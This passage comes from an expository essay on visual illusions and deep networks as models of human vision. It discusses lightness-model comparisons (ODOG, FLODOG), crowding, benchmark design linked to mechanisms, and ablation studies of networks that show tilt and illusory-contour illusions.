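Makowski and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the general factor because their figures varied too little. This is possible, but Makowski and colleagues' own task may have produced part of the factor. People who hurry will make more errors on every illusion, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores could reflect how people balance speed against accuracy. Giving the same people both this task and an earlier one would help settle the disagreement.

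### Families of illusions

Illusions may also form small groups. In *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*, Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025) reanalysed data from 85 people on 11 lightness illusions. They found significant correlations for 22 of the 55 pairs, with coefficients as high as 0.48. They then had people match the greys in 27 images and analysed the settings of 219 participants. The illusions fell into three groups: assimilation, contrast and variants of White's illusion. In a further experiment with different images, they found only the assimilation and contrast groups.

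Kobayashi and Shapiro recommend judging models by the groups of illusions they explain, not by the number of illusions they reproduce. Suppose one model reproduces five illusions, four of which come from the same process, and another reproduces three illusions that come from three separate processes. The first model scores higher but accounts for only two processes. The same caution applies to the photo-restoring networks that agreed with people in 11 of 15 cases, since those cases were not 15 independent tests.

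### What weak correlations say about mechanisms

Two illusions can share a mechanism and still be almost uncorrelated across people, because a correlation requires people to differ in the shared part. Suppose the strength of each illusion is the sum of a shared effect and a separate effect, all varying independently across people. If the shared effect has a variance of 1 and each separate effect has a variance of 9, the correlation is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. The shared effect could still account for most of the average strength of both illusions. If the shared effect were equally strong in everyone, the correlation would be zero.

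A correlation can also appear without a shared visual mechanism. Grzeczkowski and colleagues found weak evidence of a common factor, but it mainly reflected age, because several of the illusions were weaker in older people.

The weak correlations therefore count against a general susceptibility to illusions that varies from person to person, and against any theory that predicts such variation. But many illusions could still result from the same kind of computation, such as comparing a target with its surroundings. Cretenoud and colleagues say that their 2019 study cannot identify mechanisms, although they also take it to challenge common explanations for whole classes of illusions. That challenge seems too strong unless the explanations also say that people differ in the common process. The laboratory's summary, EPFL's *Visual illusions*, more cautiously leaves open whether illusions share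 an underlying structure.

### Are illusions trivia?

Some researchers doubt that effects like these deserve so much attention. According to Bowers and colleagues, Love and Mok describe the results of laboratory psychology as "cognitive science trivia". Love and Mok cite "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", a 1973 paper in which the AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that psychologists were settling one small question after another without getting closer to a theory of the whole mind.

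Summerfield and Thompson are less dismissive of the findings and object mainly to models that explain only a few of them. A model of crowding, for instance, typically can't explain filling-in, and vice versa. They have more hope for networks trained on tasks people face in everyday life.

The unsettled debate over the Müller-Lyer figure gives these critics some support. If most illusions have separate causes, explaining one may not help much in explaining others.

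Bowers and colleagues reply that illusions of size, colour and motion reflect the mechanisms that recover the properties of the world from the image on the retina. If so, studying illusions is a way to study the main job of vision. They also point out that every science breaks complex phenomena into parts, and that current deep networks explain neither crowding nor filling-in. Controlled experiments also show what needs fixing in the networks. For example, experiments that revealed how heavily networks rely on texture led to specific proposals for making them rely more on shape.

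This is a good reason not to dismiss laboratory findings altogether, but it doesn't establish that any particular illusion comes from a mechanism that recovers the properties of the world. That explanation is plausible for simultaneous contrast, which may arise because the visual system allows for the lighting. It is less obvious for the Rotating Snakes, which may need only saturation in motion detectors. Researchers have to argue for it separately for each illusion, or at least for each family of illusions.

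### Modelling people and learning principles

Biscione and colleagues hold that a model of human vision should show even unexplained illusions. Lonnqvist and colleagues object that the same could be said of every feature of human vision, and that a model that had to include them all would become a replica of the brain. They also note that some people do not see certain illusions, so it is unclear which observer a model should match.

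Modellers can largely meet these objections by stating in advance what a model covers and whose responses it should match. A model of how adults judge length should show the Müller-Lyer illusion, but it can leave out the blind spot. It could represent typical adults, or include a setting that varies from person to person.

Lonnqvist and colleagues prefer to treat networks as separate visual species and study how they differ from people, as comparative biologists do with animals. Their example is the old question of whether a visual system must explicitly separate an object from its background before recognizing it. Deep networks recognize objects without this explicit step, so it is not necessary, just as feedback proved unnecessary for judging whether two shapes are the same. Here a difference between networks and people is more conclusive than a match, provided that the network actually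 performs the task and lacks the feature in question. With illusions, whether the network lacks the feature depends on the readout.

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers having different aims. Those who want to model human vision need to account for what people see, including any quirks within the model's scope, while those who want to learn principles of vision need to find out what any system must do to see well. A result can therefore matter a great deal for one aim and hardly at all for the other.

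| Effect | Modelling human vision | Learning principles of vision |
|---|---|---|
| Filling-in at the blind spot | A model that includes the gap in the eye's view should show it. Other models can leave it out. | Its absence from a network that receives complete images is uninformative. |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | A model of human length judgements should show it, whatever the cause. | A network that judges length well in ordinary scenes without it would show that the illusion is avoidable. |
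| Simultaneous contrast | A model of human lightness perception should show it. | If it appeared only in networks that learned to correct for lighting, that task would be a likely cause. |
| Rotating Snakes | A model of human motion perception that misses it is incomplete. | Networks that estimate motion well without it show that the task does not require it. |

### Crowding and uncrowding

The same distinction helps with crowding, which Lonnqvist and colleagues consider a much better test for networks than illusions. Crowding is the difficulty of identifying an object when other objects, called flankers, are close by. It is strongest away from the point where a person is looking. A letter that is easy to read on its own in the corner of the eye may become unreadable between two others. Crowding reduces accuracy rather than biasing perception in one direction, so it isn't an illusion like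 the Müller-Lyer figure, but it also shows how surroundings affect a target.

In simple displays, crowding follows Bouma's law. Flankers interfere with a target only within a certain distance of it, often about half the target's distance from the point of gaze. If a letter is 8 degrees from that point, flankers within about 4 degrees of the letter make it harder to read.

Bouma's law does not always hold. In an effect called uncrowding, adding more flankers sometimes makes the target easier to identify, even if the new ones are outside Bouma's distance. For example, a person may have to judge which of two short vertical lines is further to the left. A square drawn around the lines makes this harder, but adding a row of squares on either side can make it easier again. Biscione and colleagues describe the added shapes as grouping together, so that they separate from the target.

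Uncrowding is a problem for models that simply pool information from neighbouring points, as the early layers of many networks do. If a model averages a target with two equally strong flankers, the target contributes a third of the result, and with six flankers it contributes a seventh. Extra flankers can reduce the target's share further, or leave it unchanged if they are outside the pooled area, but they can't increase it.

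Lonnqvist and colleagues report that many deep networks failed to reproduce uncrowding, while a model with an explicit segmentation stage, which divides the image into separate groups, could reproduce it. This is evidence against networks without suitable grouping as models of human vision, and it suggests that adding such grouping could help. It does not rule out deep networks in general.

In human crowding, a flanker on the far side of the target from the point of gaze interferes more than one on the near side. Researchers believe this comes from the uneven distribution of light-sensitive cells in the eye, so Lonnqvist and colleagues would also not require a model without that unevenness to show it. This is reasonable, but the same reasoning may apply to Bouma's law, which depends on the distance from the point of gaze. A network that treats all parts of an image alike has no such point,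 so at least some of ordinary crowding may be hardware-specific. Uncrowding is harder to attribute to hardware, because it depends on how the flankers group together.

Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that any successful system for recognizing objects must cope with crowding, because objects rarely appear alone, and that researchers should reject a model that shows neither crowding nor uncrowding. The second claim follows from the first only if the model is meant to represent human vision, because a system can cope with clutter without failing in it as people do. Later, they say that the networks' failure to show human-like crowding is "not actually a failure" but a clue to what different kinds of vision require. This is compatible with their call to reject models if that call concerns models of human vision and the later remark concerns vision in general.

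Networks can recognize many objects without human-like grouping, and Lonnqvist and colleagues ask whether segmentation has a computational advantage or merely results from our environment or evolution. Researchers could test this by training networks with and without a segmentation stage until they recognize isolated objects equally well, then comparing them in cluttered scenes. If the networks with segmentation did consistently better and also showed uncrowding, uncrowding would look like a sign of a generally useful process. If they did no better, uncrowding might still be essential to a model of human vision, but there would be less reason to expect it in other systems that see well.

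## What links a benchmark to a mechanism

Training networks with and without a segmentation stage would help researchers explain uncrowding, because different results would favour different explanations. Many benchmarks record only whether a network makes the same errors as people, and their possible results don't favour different explanations.

A *mechanism-linked benchmark* includes conditions where at least two stated hypotheses about the process behind an effect predict different responses, and its scoring distinguishes those responses. The term is not established. This working definition combines what philosophers of science require of a model that explains a mechanism with vision scientists' advice on designing experiments.

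### Correspondence and causes

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains how a mechanism works only if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A tide table predicts high water accurately but fails this condition, because nothing in it corresponds to the moon's pull on the sea. A model can meet the condition and still leave out or simplify many details.

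A deep network can hardly meet a strict version of this condition, because most of its units have no known counterpart in the brain. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who also argue that hard tasks force systems to converge, propose a looser version. The model must run, producing responses from images, and its parts must correspond to parts of the brain at some level of abstraction. Groups of units may correspond to groups of cells after a mathematical transformation, ideally one no more flexible than is needed to match one individual's brain to another's. This standard is sensible, since two people presumably see by the same mechanisms without having identical cells. But the choice of transformation matters a lot, because a flexible enough one can make very different systems appear to correspond.

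A match with human vision means little until someone specifies what in the network corresponds to what in human vision. Saying that a network shows the Müller-Lyer illusion implies only that its response corresponds to the human one. A more specific claim would be that one of its layers averages over the whole figure, as early human vision may do, and an experiment could show that this is false.

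The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causes explains what such an experiment involves. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y while everything else that affects Y stays the same, apart from what X itself changes. Detaching the fins from a Müller-Lyer line is an intervention in this sense. If the estimated length changes and nothing else relevant in the picture does, the attached fins caused the bias.

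But this intervention only shows that the fins matter, which is already part of every theory of the illusion. A benchmark can therefore consist entirely of well-controlled experiments and still have no link to a mechanism. To learn about the process inside a network, researchers must either change that process or find pictures that rival processes would respond to differently.

### What the benchmark must contain

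Linking a benchmark to a mechanism first requires a stated hypothesis and a named rival. The hypothesis must be precise enough for some results to count against it, as in any severe test. The rival is just as important, because a result that both hypotheses predict supports neither over the other.

The benchmark then needs conditions for which the hypotheses predict different results. Funke and colleagues describe one way to create them, using controversial stimuli, artificial images designed to make two models respond differently. An illusion figure can also provide such a condition, but how famous it is doesn't indicate whether it will.

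The conditions must also isolate the factor in dispute. Confounds can distort the results of even a large benchmark of photographs. Biscione and colleagues cite a study by Malhotra and Bowers, which found that Brain-Score's predictions for two visual areas, V4 and IT, depended largely on scene backgrounds, although the benchmark is supposed to concern object recognition. Changing one factor at a time is the simplest way to avoid such problems, but an experiment that tests every combination of several factors can also separate their effects.

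Isolating the factor in an illusion usually requires a matched control. Ranka and Chopra compared colour illusions with versions that showed the same objects on plain white. At the layers they had chosen in advance, the difference in activity between the two target regions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large in the illusions as in the controls. Some difference therefore remained in the controls, and a study without them would have attributed it to the illusion. However, a plain white background removes much more than the inducer, so a closer control would have been more informative.

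The researcher must choose the readout in advance, or at least correct for having tried several, because searching through many layers makes false positives more likely. The test should also be as similar as possible for networks and people. Funke and colleagues found that a previously reported difference between networks and people in recognising objects did not hold up under more similar conditions.

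A benchmark must report results for each condition. Suppose two hypotheses agree on nine of a benchmark's figures and disagree on the tenth. A network that behaves as the wrong hypothesis predicts could score 90 per cent, and its single failure would be the only informative result. Wichmann and Geirhos similarly object to ranking models on a single scale, because a model can be good in one respect and poor in another, and because rankings discourage new approaches that start out with lower scores.

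A researcher can find out which of two processes a network uses without testing people. But to claim that people use the same process, the researcher must know how people respond in conditions where the two hypotheses predict different responses.

Three other features strengthen the link but are not always necessary. Comparing the model with the size of the illusion in humans and testing several inducer strengths both make accidental agreement less likely. Testing several strengths becomes necessary if the hypotheses differ only about the shape of the curve relating inducer strength to illusion size. New stimuli guard against models tuned to fit the familiar figures, and they become essential when a network may have learned the answers from its training data.

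### White's effect

Simultaneous contrast is a poor test of how a system computes lightness, because very different theories predict it. White's effect, which Michael White described in 1979, is a better test. The figure consists of black and white stripes, vertical in this example. A grey patch replaces a short length of one black stripe, and an identical patch replaces a short length of one white stripe. The patch on the black stripe touches black above and below, but its long sides touch white. People see it as lighter than the other patch.

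Kobayashi and Shapiro's larger matching experiment used a scale from 0 to 255. People's settings for the two targets differed by an average of 16.0 in a version of White's figure with thick stripes and 8.1 in simultaneous contrast with large targets.

One hypothesis is that lightness depends on local contrast, the difference between a target and the regions it touches. A likely mechanism is lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress one another. *A Neurocomputational account of the role of contour facilitation in brightness perception* explains that lateral inhibition lowers the response to grey next to a white border and raises it next to a black one. This accounts for simultaneous contrast but not White's effect.

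A small calculation shows why. Suppose black is 0, grey is 0.5 and white is 1, and each patch is twice as tall as it is wide, so two thirds of its border runs along its sides. For the patch on the black stripe, the average shade along the border is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.67. The local contrast is 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, so the patch should look darker than it is. For the patch on the white stripe, the contrast is 0.5 − 0.33 = +0.17, so it should look lighter. But people see the patch on the black stripe as lighter and the patch on the white stripe as darker.

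In simultaneous contrast, the same rule gives +0.5 for the patch on black and −0.5 for the patch on white, as in human vision. Nedimović, Zdravković and Domijan (2022), in *Empirical evaluation of computational models of lightness perception*, compared eight models with the responses of 85 people. They found the same pattern in a high-pass model, which in effect subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original. The model predicted simultaneous contrast but reversed White's effect.

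The opposite hypothesis is that a target blends with the regions it touches. This explains White's effect, because the patch on the black stripe mostly touches white. But it wrongly predicts that a patch on a plain black background looks darker, so neither simple process can explain both figures.

### How ODOG explains both figures

The Oriented Difference of Gaussians model, or ODOG, can. Barbara Blakeslee and Mark McCourt introduced it in 1999. It is a fixed sequence of operations inspired by early stages of the visual cortex, and it needs no training:

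1. ODOG applies 42 filters to the image, in seven sizes and six orientations. Each filter takes a weighted average over a small round area and subtracts a weighted average over a longer area with the same centre. The filter therefore compares each spot with its neighbours along one direction.
2. For each orientation, the model adds up the outputs of the seven sizes, giving them slightly different weights. This leaves six maps of the image.
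3. It measures the overall activity in each map by squaring every value, averaging the squares over the whole image and taking the square root.
4. It divides each map by its overall activity, a step called normalisation.
5. It averages the six maps. A higher value at a point means that the point should look lighter.

If Q is a map's value at a point and M is that map's overall activity, the output at that point is:

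R = (Q₁/M₁ + Q₂/M₂ + … + Q₆/M₆) ÷ 6

The fourth step, normalisation, matters because without it the comparisons in different directions can cancel out. In a simplified version with one filter size and two directions, the sideways comparison for the patch on the black stripe gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the up-and-down comparison gives 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, which add up to zero.

But the sideways comparison also responds strongly to the stripes. It gives −1 on black stripes and +1 on white ones, so its overall activity is about 1. The up-and-down comparison gives zero along a plain stripe and responds only near the patches. If its response has a size of 0.5 over 4 per cent of the image, its overall activity is √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.1. After normalisation, the output for the patch is:

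(−0.5/1 + 0.5/0.1) ÷ 2 = +2.25

The patch on the white stripe gets −2.25 (in arbitrary units), so the model predicts White's effect in the right direction. Normalisation reduces the response to the repetitive stripes, so the contrast at the ends of the patches dominates. In simultaneous contrast, both comparisons are positive for the patch on black, and they stay positive when divided by positive numbers.

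### From ODOG to FLODOG

ODOG's normalisation depends on the whole image. Alan Robinson and colleagues objected in 2007 that this would require brain cells that respond to enormous areas. Their first alternative, LODOG, divides the value at each point in a map by the activity nearby. Ollech (2024) reports in *Comparing the Performance of Computational Models of Human Visual Perception* that the most successful version used a bell-shaped window with a standard deviation of 4 degrees of visual angle, roughly two thumb widths at arm's length.

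Their second alternative, FLODOG, also takes filter size into account:

1. FLODOG applies the same 42 filters but does not add up the outputs before normalising them.
2. For each output, it measures the activity around each point, using a window whose size depends on the size of the filter.
3. This measure also includes filters of other sizes at the same orientation, but the filter's own activity counts most.
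4. FLODOG divides each output by this local activity and then combines all 42.

All three models can predict the standard White's figure, so we need other pictures to tell them apart. Suppose a picture contains one White's figure with vertical stripes and another with horizontal stripes. In the simplified calculation, each comparison now responds strongly to stripes in half the picture, so each has an overall activity of about √0.5, or 0.71. For the patch on a black stripe, −0.5/0.71 and +0.5/0.71 cancel, so ODOG predicts no illusion. A model that normalises locally still predicts one if its window mostly covers a single figure.

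A zig-zag version of White's figure poses the same problem for ODOG, because its stripes keep changing direction. Kobayashi and Shapiro found an average effect of 11.8 for this version, which is evidence against ODOG's normalisation over the whole image. The evidence is not conclusive, because in their analysis of individual differences the zig-zag figure grouped with assimilation illusions and not with the standard White's figure, so it may involve a partly different process.

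In the bullseye illusion, a grey target sits at the centre of black and white rings, and people see its shade shifted towards that of the ring it touches. Nedimović and colleagues found that FLODOG was the only one of the three models to predict this effect.

The table shows how the patch should look according to each hypothesis. The numbers are the average differences Kobayashi and Shapiro measured between the two targets.

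| Figure and patch | People | Local contrast | Blending | ODOG | FLODOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous contrast, patch on black | lighter (8.1) | lighter | darker | lighter | lighter |
| White's figure, patch on black stripe | lighter (16.0) | darker | lighter | lighter | lighter |
| Zig-zag version, patch on black stripe | lighter (11.8) | darker | lighter | little or no effect | lighter |
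| Bullseye with thin rings, patch touching black | darker (25.4) | lighter | darker | not darker | darker |

Blending matches people on every row except the first, simultaneous contrast. If a benchmark left out simultaneous contrast because everybody predicts it, the benchmark could not be used to reject blending. How useful a figure is depends on which hypotheses are being compared.

### Controls and graded versions

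A good control would keep the stripes and patches but remove the illusion. According to *Simple Assumptions to Improve Markov Illuminance and Reflectance*, White's effect almost disappears in people when the stripes are all lighter or all darker than the patches. Kobayashi and Shapiro used another control, a variant by Howe, for which the average effect was 0.8 and not statistically significant. If a network showed a large effect on either control, its process would differ from the human one in some respect, even if it matched people on the original figure.

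*Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle* points out that, if the patches blended with the stripes beside them, shorter patches should produce a weaker illusion. In people, shorter patches produce a stronger one, so White's figure alone provides evidence against blending.

ODOG also fails to match how the human effect changes with patch height. Ollech cites studies in which the model's prediction switched direction for tall patches, while the human effect became weaker as the patches grew taller. The simplified calculation suggests that the switch occurs because small filters in the middle of a tall patch no longer reach the black above and below, so the vertical comparison weakens and the contrast with the white sides dominates. ODOG could look like a good model of the human process if it were tested at only one patch height, but testing it at a series of heights shows the difference.

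### What a network's results would support

Suppose a researcher tests a network on these figures, using a lightness decoder and a layer chosen in advance. If the decoded patch on black is lighter in simultaneous contrast but darker in White's figure, the network's responses fit local contrast and not ODOG or FLODOG. The network would still match human vision on a benchmark with only the first figure.

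If the network agrees with people on both figures, the researcher can reject simple local contrast and simple blending as explanations of its responses, much as with the photo-restoring networks that showed both assimilation and contrast. If White's effect then disappears in the zig-zag version, the network behaves as though it normalised over the whole image, which people apparently do not do. If the effect survives in the zig-zag version and the network also agrees with people on the bullseye, FLODOG is the best of the four hypotheses.

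It would still be too early to conclude that the network uses oriented filters and local normalisation. Nedimović and colleagues found that another model, dynamic decorrelation, also predicted both White's effect and the bullseye. It suppresses the predictable parts of an image, such as the long parallel edges of the stripes, so the edges at the ends of the patches have more influence. Normalisation has a similar effect but uses a different procedure. The two models disagreed on some other displays. FLODOG failed on the reversed contrast illusion, which dynamic decorrelation predicted, while dynamic decorrelation failed on two variants of simultaneous contrast. Adding these displays to the benchmark would help distinguish between the two models as explanations of the network's behaviour.

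A high correlation with FLODOG has the same limitation. Ranka and Chopra compared FLODOG's predictions for simultaneous contrast with the activity of a network trained to remove noise, and found a rank correlation of 0.78 at one layer, which was not among the three they had named in advance. More importantly, local contrast also predicts simultaneous contrast, so the result gives no reason to prefer FLODOG. Across 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was about zero, which they attribute to FLODOG handling only shades of grey. Testing the same layer on White's figure would be much more informative.

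FLODOG is also an uncertain standard for human vision. Kobayashi and Shapiro found that it predicted the direction of 24 out of 26 illusions, compared with 18 for LODOG and 15 for ODOG. But the sizes of its predicted effects were almost unrelated to the sizes of the human effects (rank correlation 0.09). On a second set of 14 illusions, eight of them new, it got only nine directions right. Its score for the assimilation group fell from 0.97 to 0.55, where 1 normally means that it predicts the whole group. Kobayashi and Shapiro suspect that the model had been overfitted to the figures used in its original evaluation.

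Betz, Shapley and colleagues (2015), in *Noise masking of White's illusion exposes the weakness of current spatial filtering*, compared people's responses to noisy versions of White's figure with the predictions of filtering models. They concluded that such models do not capture the mechanisms behind many lightness illusions, and that contrast at the edges of surfaces is the main low-level influence. This favours models that give some edges more weight than others, although the simple border average still gets White's effect backwards. The software package stimupy reproduces the noisy figures along with each observer's measured effect, so researchers could also use them to test networks.

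Including White's figure is not enough to tie a benchmark to a mechanism. *BRI3L* (2024) has 22,366 images covering five types of brightness illusion, White's among them, but the networks' task is to detect and locate the illusions. A network can learn to recognise White's figure without misjudging the brightness of its grey patches.

### Illusions without an agreed mechanism

Many illusions have no accepted explanation, but a benchmark for one can still be linked to a mechanism. The definition requires only rival hypotheses, and a lack of agreement usually means that there are several. White's effect is an example. An early explanation relied on T-junctions, the points where the end of a patch meets the side of a stripe. These may lead the visual system to treat the patch as belonging with the stripe it interrupts. ODOG, however, predicts the illusion without identifying any junctions.

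Circular versions of White's figure have no T-junctions, yet people see a larger illusion in them, with average effects of 32 and 41 in Kobayashi and Shapiro's experiment. The larger effect probably has a different main cause, because the circular figures grouped with assimilation illusions and not with most versions of White's figure. The result therefore may not refute the T-junction explanation. The disagreement remains, but researchers can use the rival explanations to design tests. They also need to check that a new figure produces the same effect as the old one and not just one that looks similar.

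The objection is stronger when all the available hypotheses are wrong. A benchmark can then reject them one by one, but the last one left may only be the least wrong. If nobody has a hypothesis about an illusion that is precise enough to yield predictions, a benchmark for that illusion cannot yet be linked to a mechanism. Testing networks on such illusions, as Biscione and colleagues recommend, is still worthwhile if researchers present the results as observations that need explaining.

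### Room for early observations

A related worry is that demanding a mechanism would exclude useful exploratory work. Researchers discovered that PredNet produces the Rotating Snakes illusion before anyone had worked out how it might, and the discovery led to much better experiments. Wichmann and Geirhos give an example that doesn't involve illusions. The responses of some cells in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain had puzzled researchers, and results from a neural network suggested that these cells help to decide whether signals about the animal's own movement and about movement in the scene have the same source. They also observe that statistical models often come before mechanistic ones, because researchers may not know enough at first to build anything else.

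This would be a good argument against a rule that journals should publish only mechanism-linked results, but not against distinguishing those results from others. An exploratory study can report that a network shows White's effect, and a later one can test whether local normalisation is responsible. The later study needs fresh images or fresh networks, because the results that suggested a hypothesis are not an independent test of it.

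Setting the standard too high could still do harm, because researchers may choose a hypothesis that is easy to test and ignore a vaguer but more promising one. For example, a benchmark built around ODOG and local contrast could discourage work on theories about grouping or lighting, which are harder to turn into exact predictions. Benchmark designers should therefore make it easy to add conditions for new rival theories.

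### Links to computations and links to circuits

The hypotheses in a benchmark can concern any of Marr's levels, and the level affects which conditions are useful. At the computational level, one hypothesis is that vision estimates the proportion of light a surface reflects by separating it from the lighting. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions* presents one such model, MIR. As Nedimović and colleagues describe it, MIR assumes that most surfaces reflect between 3 and 90 per cent of the light, that dim lighting is more common than bright lighting, and that edges between surfaces are more common than edges of shadows. It then looks for the combination of surfaces and lighting that best satisfies these assumptions. The original version did not predict White's effect, but *Simple Assumptions to Improve Markov Illuminance and Reflectance* describes a modified version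 that does.

To test this hypothesis against local contrast, a benchmark could keep the regions next to a target fixed and change the rest of the picture so that the target appears to lie in shadow. If the network relies only on local contrast, its estimate should not change. If the estimate becomes lighter, as expected of a system that allows for dim lighting, this is evidence of a link at the computational level, namely that the network and people both use cues to lighting when judging surfaces. The result would not show that the network searches for the best combination as MIR does, since a quite different procedure might use the same cues.

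At the circuit level, a hypothesis specifies connections between cells. *A Neurodynamical Model of Brightness Induction in V1* attributes White's effect to interactions in the primary visual cortex. Cells that prefer the stripes' orientation respond strongly to the stripes around a patch and excite inhibitory cells, which reduce the response to the patch's long edges. This model meets Kaplan and Craver's condition more directly than ODOG does, because its variables stand for groups of cells and the connections between them. ODOG's filters have plausible counterparts in the cortex, but its normalisation over the whole image probably doesn't.

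FLODOG divides by nearby activity, and the brain may use this kind of inhibition to do something close to that division. If so, FLODOG and the circuit model could respond almost identically to every picture, and no set of images would distinguish them. But the circuit model predicts that blocking the inhibitory cells would weaken or eliminate White's effect, while FLODOG makes no prediction because it has no such cells. Testing a circuit-level hypothesis like this requires intervening inside the system, which is far easier in a network than in a person.

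## Changing parts of a network to find what produces an illusion

The simplest way to intervene on a network is to remove or silence one part and measure the illusion before and after. If the illusion weakens, that part probably helped to produce it, as long as the network still performs its ordinary task. A network that can no longer detect real edges won't detect illusory ones either, so in that case the loss of the illusion reveals little about its cause.

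### What removing a part can show

Researchers call this kind of intervention ablation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two common versions. Zero ablation sets a part's activity to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activity over the training data. Zero ablation is simpler, but if the part is rarely inactive, later layers may receive a signal unlike any they received in training. This disruption can make the part look more important than it is. A sensible control is to set the same number of randomly chosen parts to zero and check that the illusion survives.

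A part is necessary for the illusion in a given network if removing the part eliminates the illusion, and it contributes if removing it only weakens the illusion. A part is sufficient if adding it produces the illusion in a network that didn't show it before, although the part still relies on the rest of that network. These findings may not apply to other networks.

Removing parts one at a time can also understate their role. If either of two pathways can produce the full illusion, removing just one leaves the illusion intact, so a researcher who never removes both will conclude that neither matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which later parts of a network compensate for the missing one. It also discusses a problem with patching, which means copying activity from one run of the network into another. Patching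 can change the network's behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use, which overstates the part's role.

### A circuit for the tilt illusion

Interventions are easier to interpret in a model built around a specific circuit. In *Complementary Surrounds Explain Diverse Contextual Phenomena Across Visual Modalities*, Mély, Linsley and Serre (2018) proposed a circuit to explain illusions in which the surroundings change how a target looks. The circuit is modelled on the primary visual cortex, and each cell in it responds most to stripes at a certain angle in a certain place. Other cells tuned to the same angle excite the cell if they are just outside that place and inhibit it if they are further away.

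Excitation adds the same amount regardless of how active the receiving cell is, while inhibition subtracts more from a cell that is already active. This difference can explain both directions of the tilt illusion, in which a pattern appears tilted away from a background at a similar angle and slightly towards one at a very different angle.

In an example with invented numbers, an upright patch (0 degrees) produces a response of 100 in cells that prefer 0 degrees, 50 each in cells that prefer −20 and +20 degrees, and 2 each in cells that prefer −70 and +70 degrees. The average preferred angle, weighted by response, is 0 degrees. A background tilted by +20 degrees removes 40 per cent of the response of the cells that prefer +20 degrees and then adds 5, so their response falls from 50 to 35. The average moves to −1.6 degrees, away from the background. With a background at +70 degrees, the same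 rule raises the response of the cells that prefer +70 degrees from 2 to 6.2, because the inhibition removes only 0.8. The average moves to +1.4 degrees, towards the background.

Mély and colleagues set the strengths of the model's connections to reproduce recordings from the primary visual cortex. They kept these strengths fixed when they compared the model with human judgements of angle, motion, colour and depth, adjusting only the image scale and how narrowly the cells were tuned. The model reproduced the tilt illusion's change of direction. It also matched a similar motion illusion, in which people's judgements shift away from the background's direction but never towards it. Because the connection strengths came from recordings of cells, this match is better evidence than one from a model fitted to the illusions.

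### Training the illusion away

The 2018 circuit may explain how a brain produces the tilt illusion, but not why a brain would contain such a circuit. In *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection* (2020), Linsley, Kim and colleagues built a trainable version of the circuit into a network called γ-Net, which they trained to trace the outlines of objects in photographs. γ-Net processes each image in eight rounds. Its horizontal connections link different places within a layer, and its top-down connections carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones.

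On a standard test of outline detection, where 1 is a perfect score, γ-Net scored 0.802 and people scored 0.803. The best earlier network, BDCN, which has no feedback, scored 0.806. But when neither network was trained on artificially varied copies of the photographs, γ-Net did as well with a tenth of the training set as BDCN did with all of it.

The researchers then trained decoders to estimate the angle of uniform stripes from each network's output, and the decoders did this almost perfectly. When the researchers showed the networks a striped patch on a striped background, the estimates from γ-Net shifted in both directions, much as human judgements do, but the estimates from BDCN did not.

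Without top-down connections, γ-Net still showed the shift away from the background but not the shift towards it. The shift towards the background returned when the horizontal connections spanned 15 points instead of 3, so the full illusion required top-down connections only when the horizontal ones were short. A plausible explanation is that the shift towards the background depends on signals from a wide area, which either top-down or long horizontal connections can supply. But every altered version of γ-Net traced outlines less well than the full network, so some changes in the illusion may be due to worse performance overall.

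Linsley and colleagues removed the illusion from γ-Net to see what else changed. They kept the decoder fixed and retrained γ-Net until it gave the correct angle for a patch on a striped background. A control copy had the same extra training with uniform stripes, which produce no illusion. Both copies got worse at tracing outlines, but the one that lost the illusion got significantly worse than the control (p < 0.001) and now favoured fine edges over object boundaries.

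The researchers conclude that the illusion is a by-product of an efficient way to find contours. The experiment supports this for γ-Net, where the illusion and the skill evidently depend on some of the same connections. But the retraining also taught the network to ignore whatever surrounds a patch, and a network probably needs the surroundings to tell an object's boundary from its texture. The loss of skill may therefore come from ignoring context in general rather than from losing the illusion in particular. The researchers also compared only one retrained copy with one control, so the p-value describes variation across the 200 test photographs, not across networks. BDCN traced outlines just as accurately without the illusion, so accurate outlines don't require it, though the tilt illusion may still come with learning quickly from few examples.

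### Adding feedback

Recordings from animals suggest that the brain's response to illusory contours depends on feedback from later visual areas. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by adding feedback to a network and then removing its components.

Their network has three layers. It first learned to reconstruct small photographs, and then to tell squares from sets of four notched discs at random angles. Only after training did the researchers show it discs with all the notches facing inward, as in a Kanizsa figure, and discs with all the notches facing outward, which produce no illusion in people. At each step, a layer updates its activity as follows:

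new activity = β × signal from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old activity − α × correction

The correction adjusts the layer so that it predicts the layer below more accurately. The usual settings were 0.2 for β, and 0.1 for λ and α. The table gives the average probability that the networks assigned to "square".

| Network | Real square | Notches inward | Notches outward |
|---|---|---|---|
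| Three designs without feedback | 0.999 | 0.002–0.003 | 0.002 |
| Feedback network, first step | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Feedback network, step 100 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.201 |

The networks without feedback recognised real squares almost perfectly, so their failure was specific to illusory ones. Two of them had about as many adjustable weights as the feedback network, which rules out size as the explanation. But feedback also raised the probability for outward notches, to 0.201. Subtracting this from the 0.478 for inward notches leaves 0.277, which is a fairer measure of the illusion than 0.478 alone.

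In the reconstructed pictures, the inside of the illusory square differed in brightness from its background by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that people see. A real square would differ by 0.3 to 0.6, but the illusory difference was still 5 to 10 times as large as in the control images.

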